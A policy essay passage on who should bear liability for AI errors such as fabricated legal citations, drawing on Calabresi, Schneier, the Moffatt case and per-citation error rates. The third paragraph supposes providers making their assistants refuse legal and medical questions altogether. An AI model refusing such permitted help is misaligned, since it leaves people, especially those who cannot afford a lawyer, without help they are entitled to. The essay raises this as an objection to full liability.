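In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For many AI errors, that is the provider. Free Law Project offers a connector that lets several popular AI assistants look up real cases, but each user has to set it up. If the assistants' makers switched it on for legal questions, millions of people would not have to set it up themselves. Liu and colleagues recommend building this kind of verification into free models and automatically switching to a stronger model for high-stakes legal questions.

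Willison (2026) quotes a passage, attributed to the security expert Bruce Schneier, which argues that companies should be as liable for errors in AI-written summaries as they would be for errors in summaries by human writers. Otherwise the law would reward companies for replacing people with software that can't be blamed. The comparison is strongest for organisations like Air Canada that put AI in an employee's place. Equal liability would also counter the incentive, seen in ChatGPT's automatic switch, to run fewer checks than users need.

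The main objection to holding providers liable for every error is that they could refuse legal and medical questions altogether. This would most hurt people who can't afford a lawyer, who are also the people courts expect AI to help most. A duty of reasonable care, as in *Moffatt*, avoids much of this problem, because a provider would be liable for leaving out a cheap and reliable check but not for every mistake. Full liability could also make users careless, though lawyers would still have good reason to be careful because their licences are at risk.

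Providers also know, or can find out, how often their systems fail at particular tasks, while a user sees only a handful of answers. At GPT-5.1's measured rate of 6.57%, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one bad citation, if the errors were independent. At the mid-2024 rate of 1.23%, the chance would be about 22%. A lawyer told only that ChatGPT can make mistakes can't tell which of these risks applies. If a company relies on a disclaimer in its defence, a court could reasonably ask whether the disclaimer included the error rate for the kind of task at issue.
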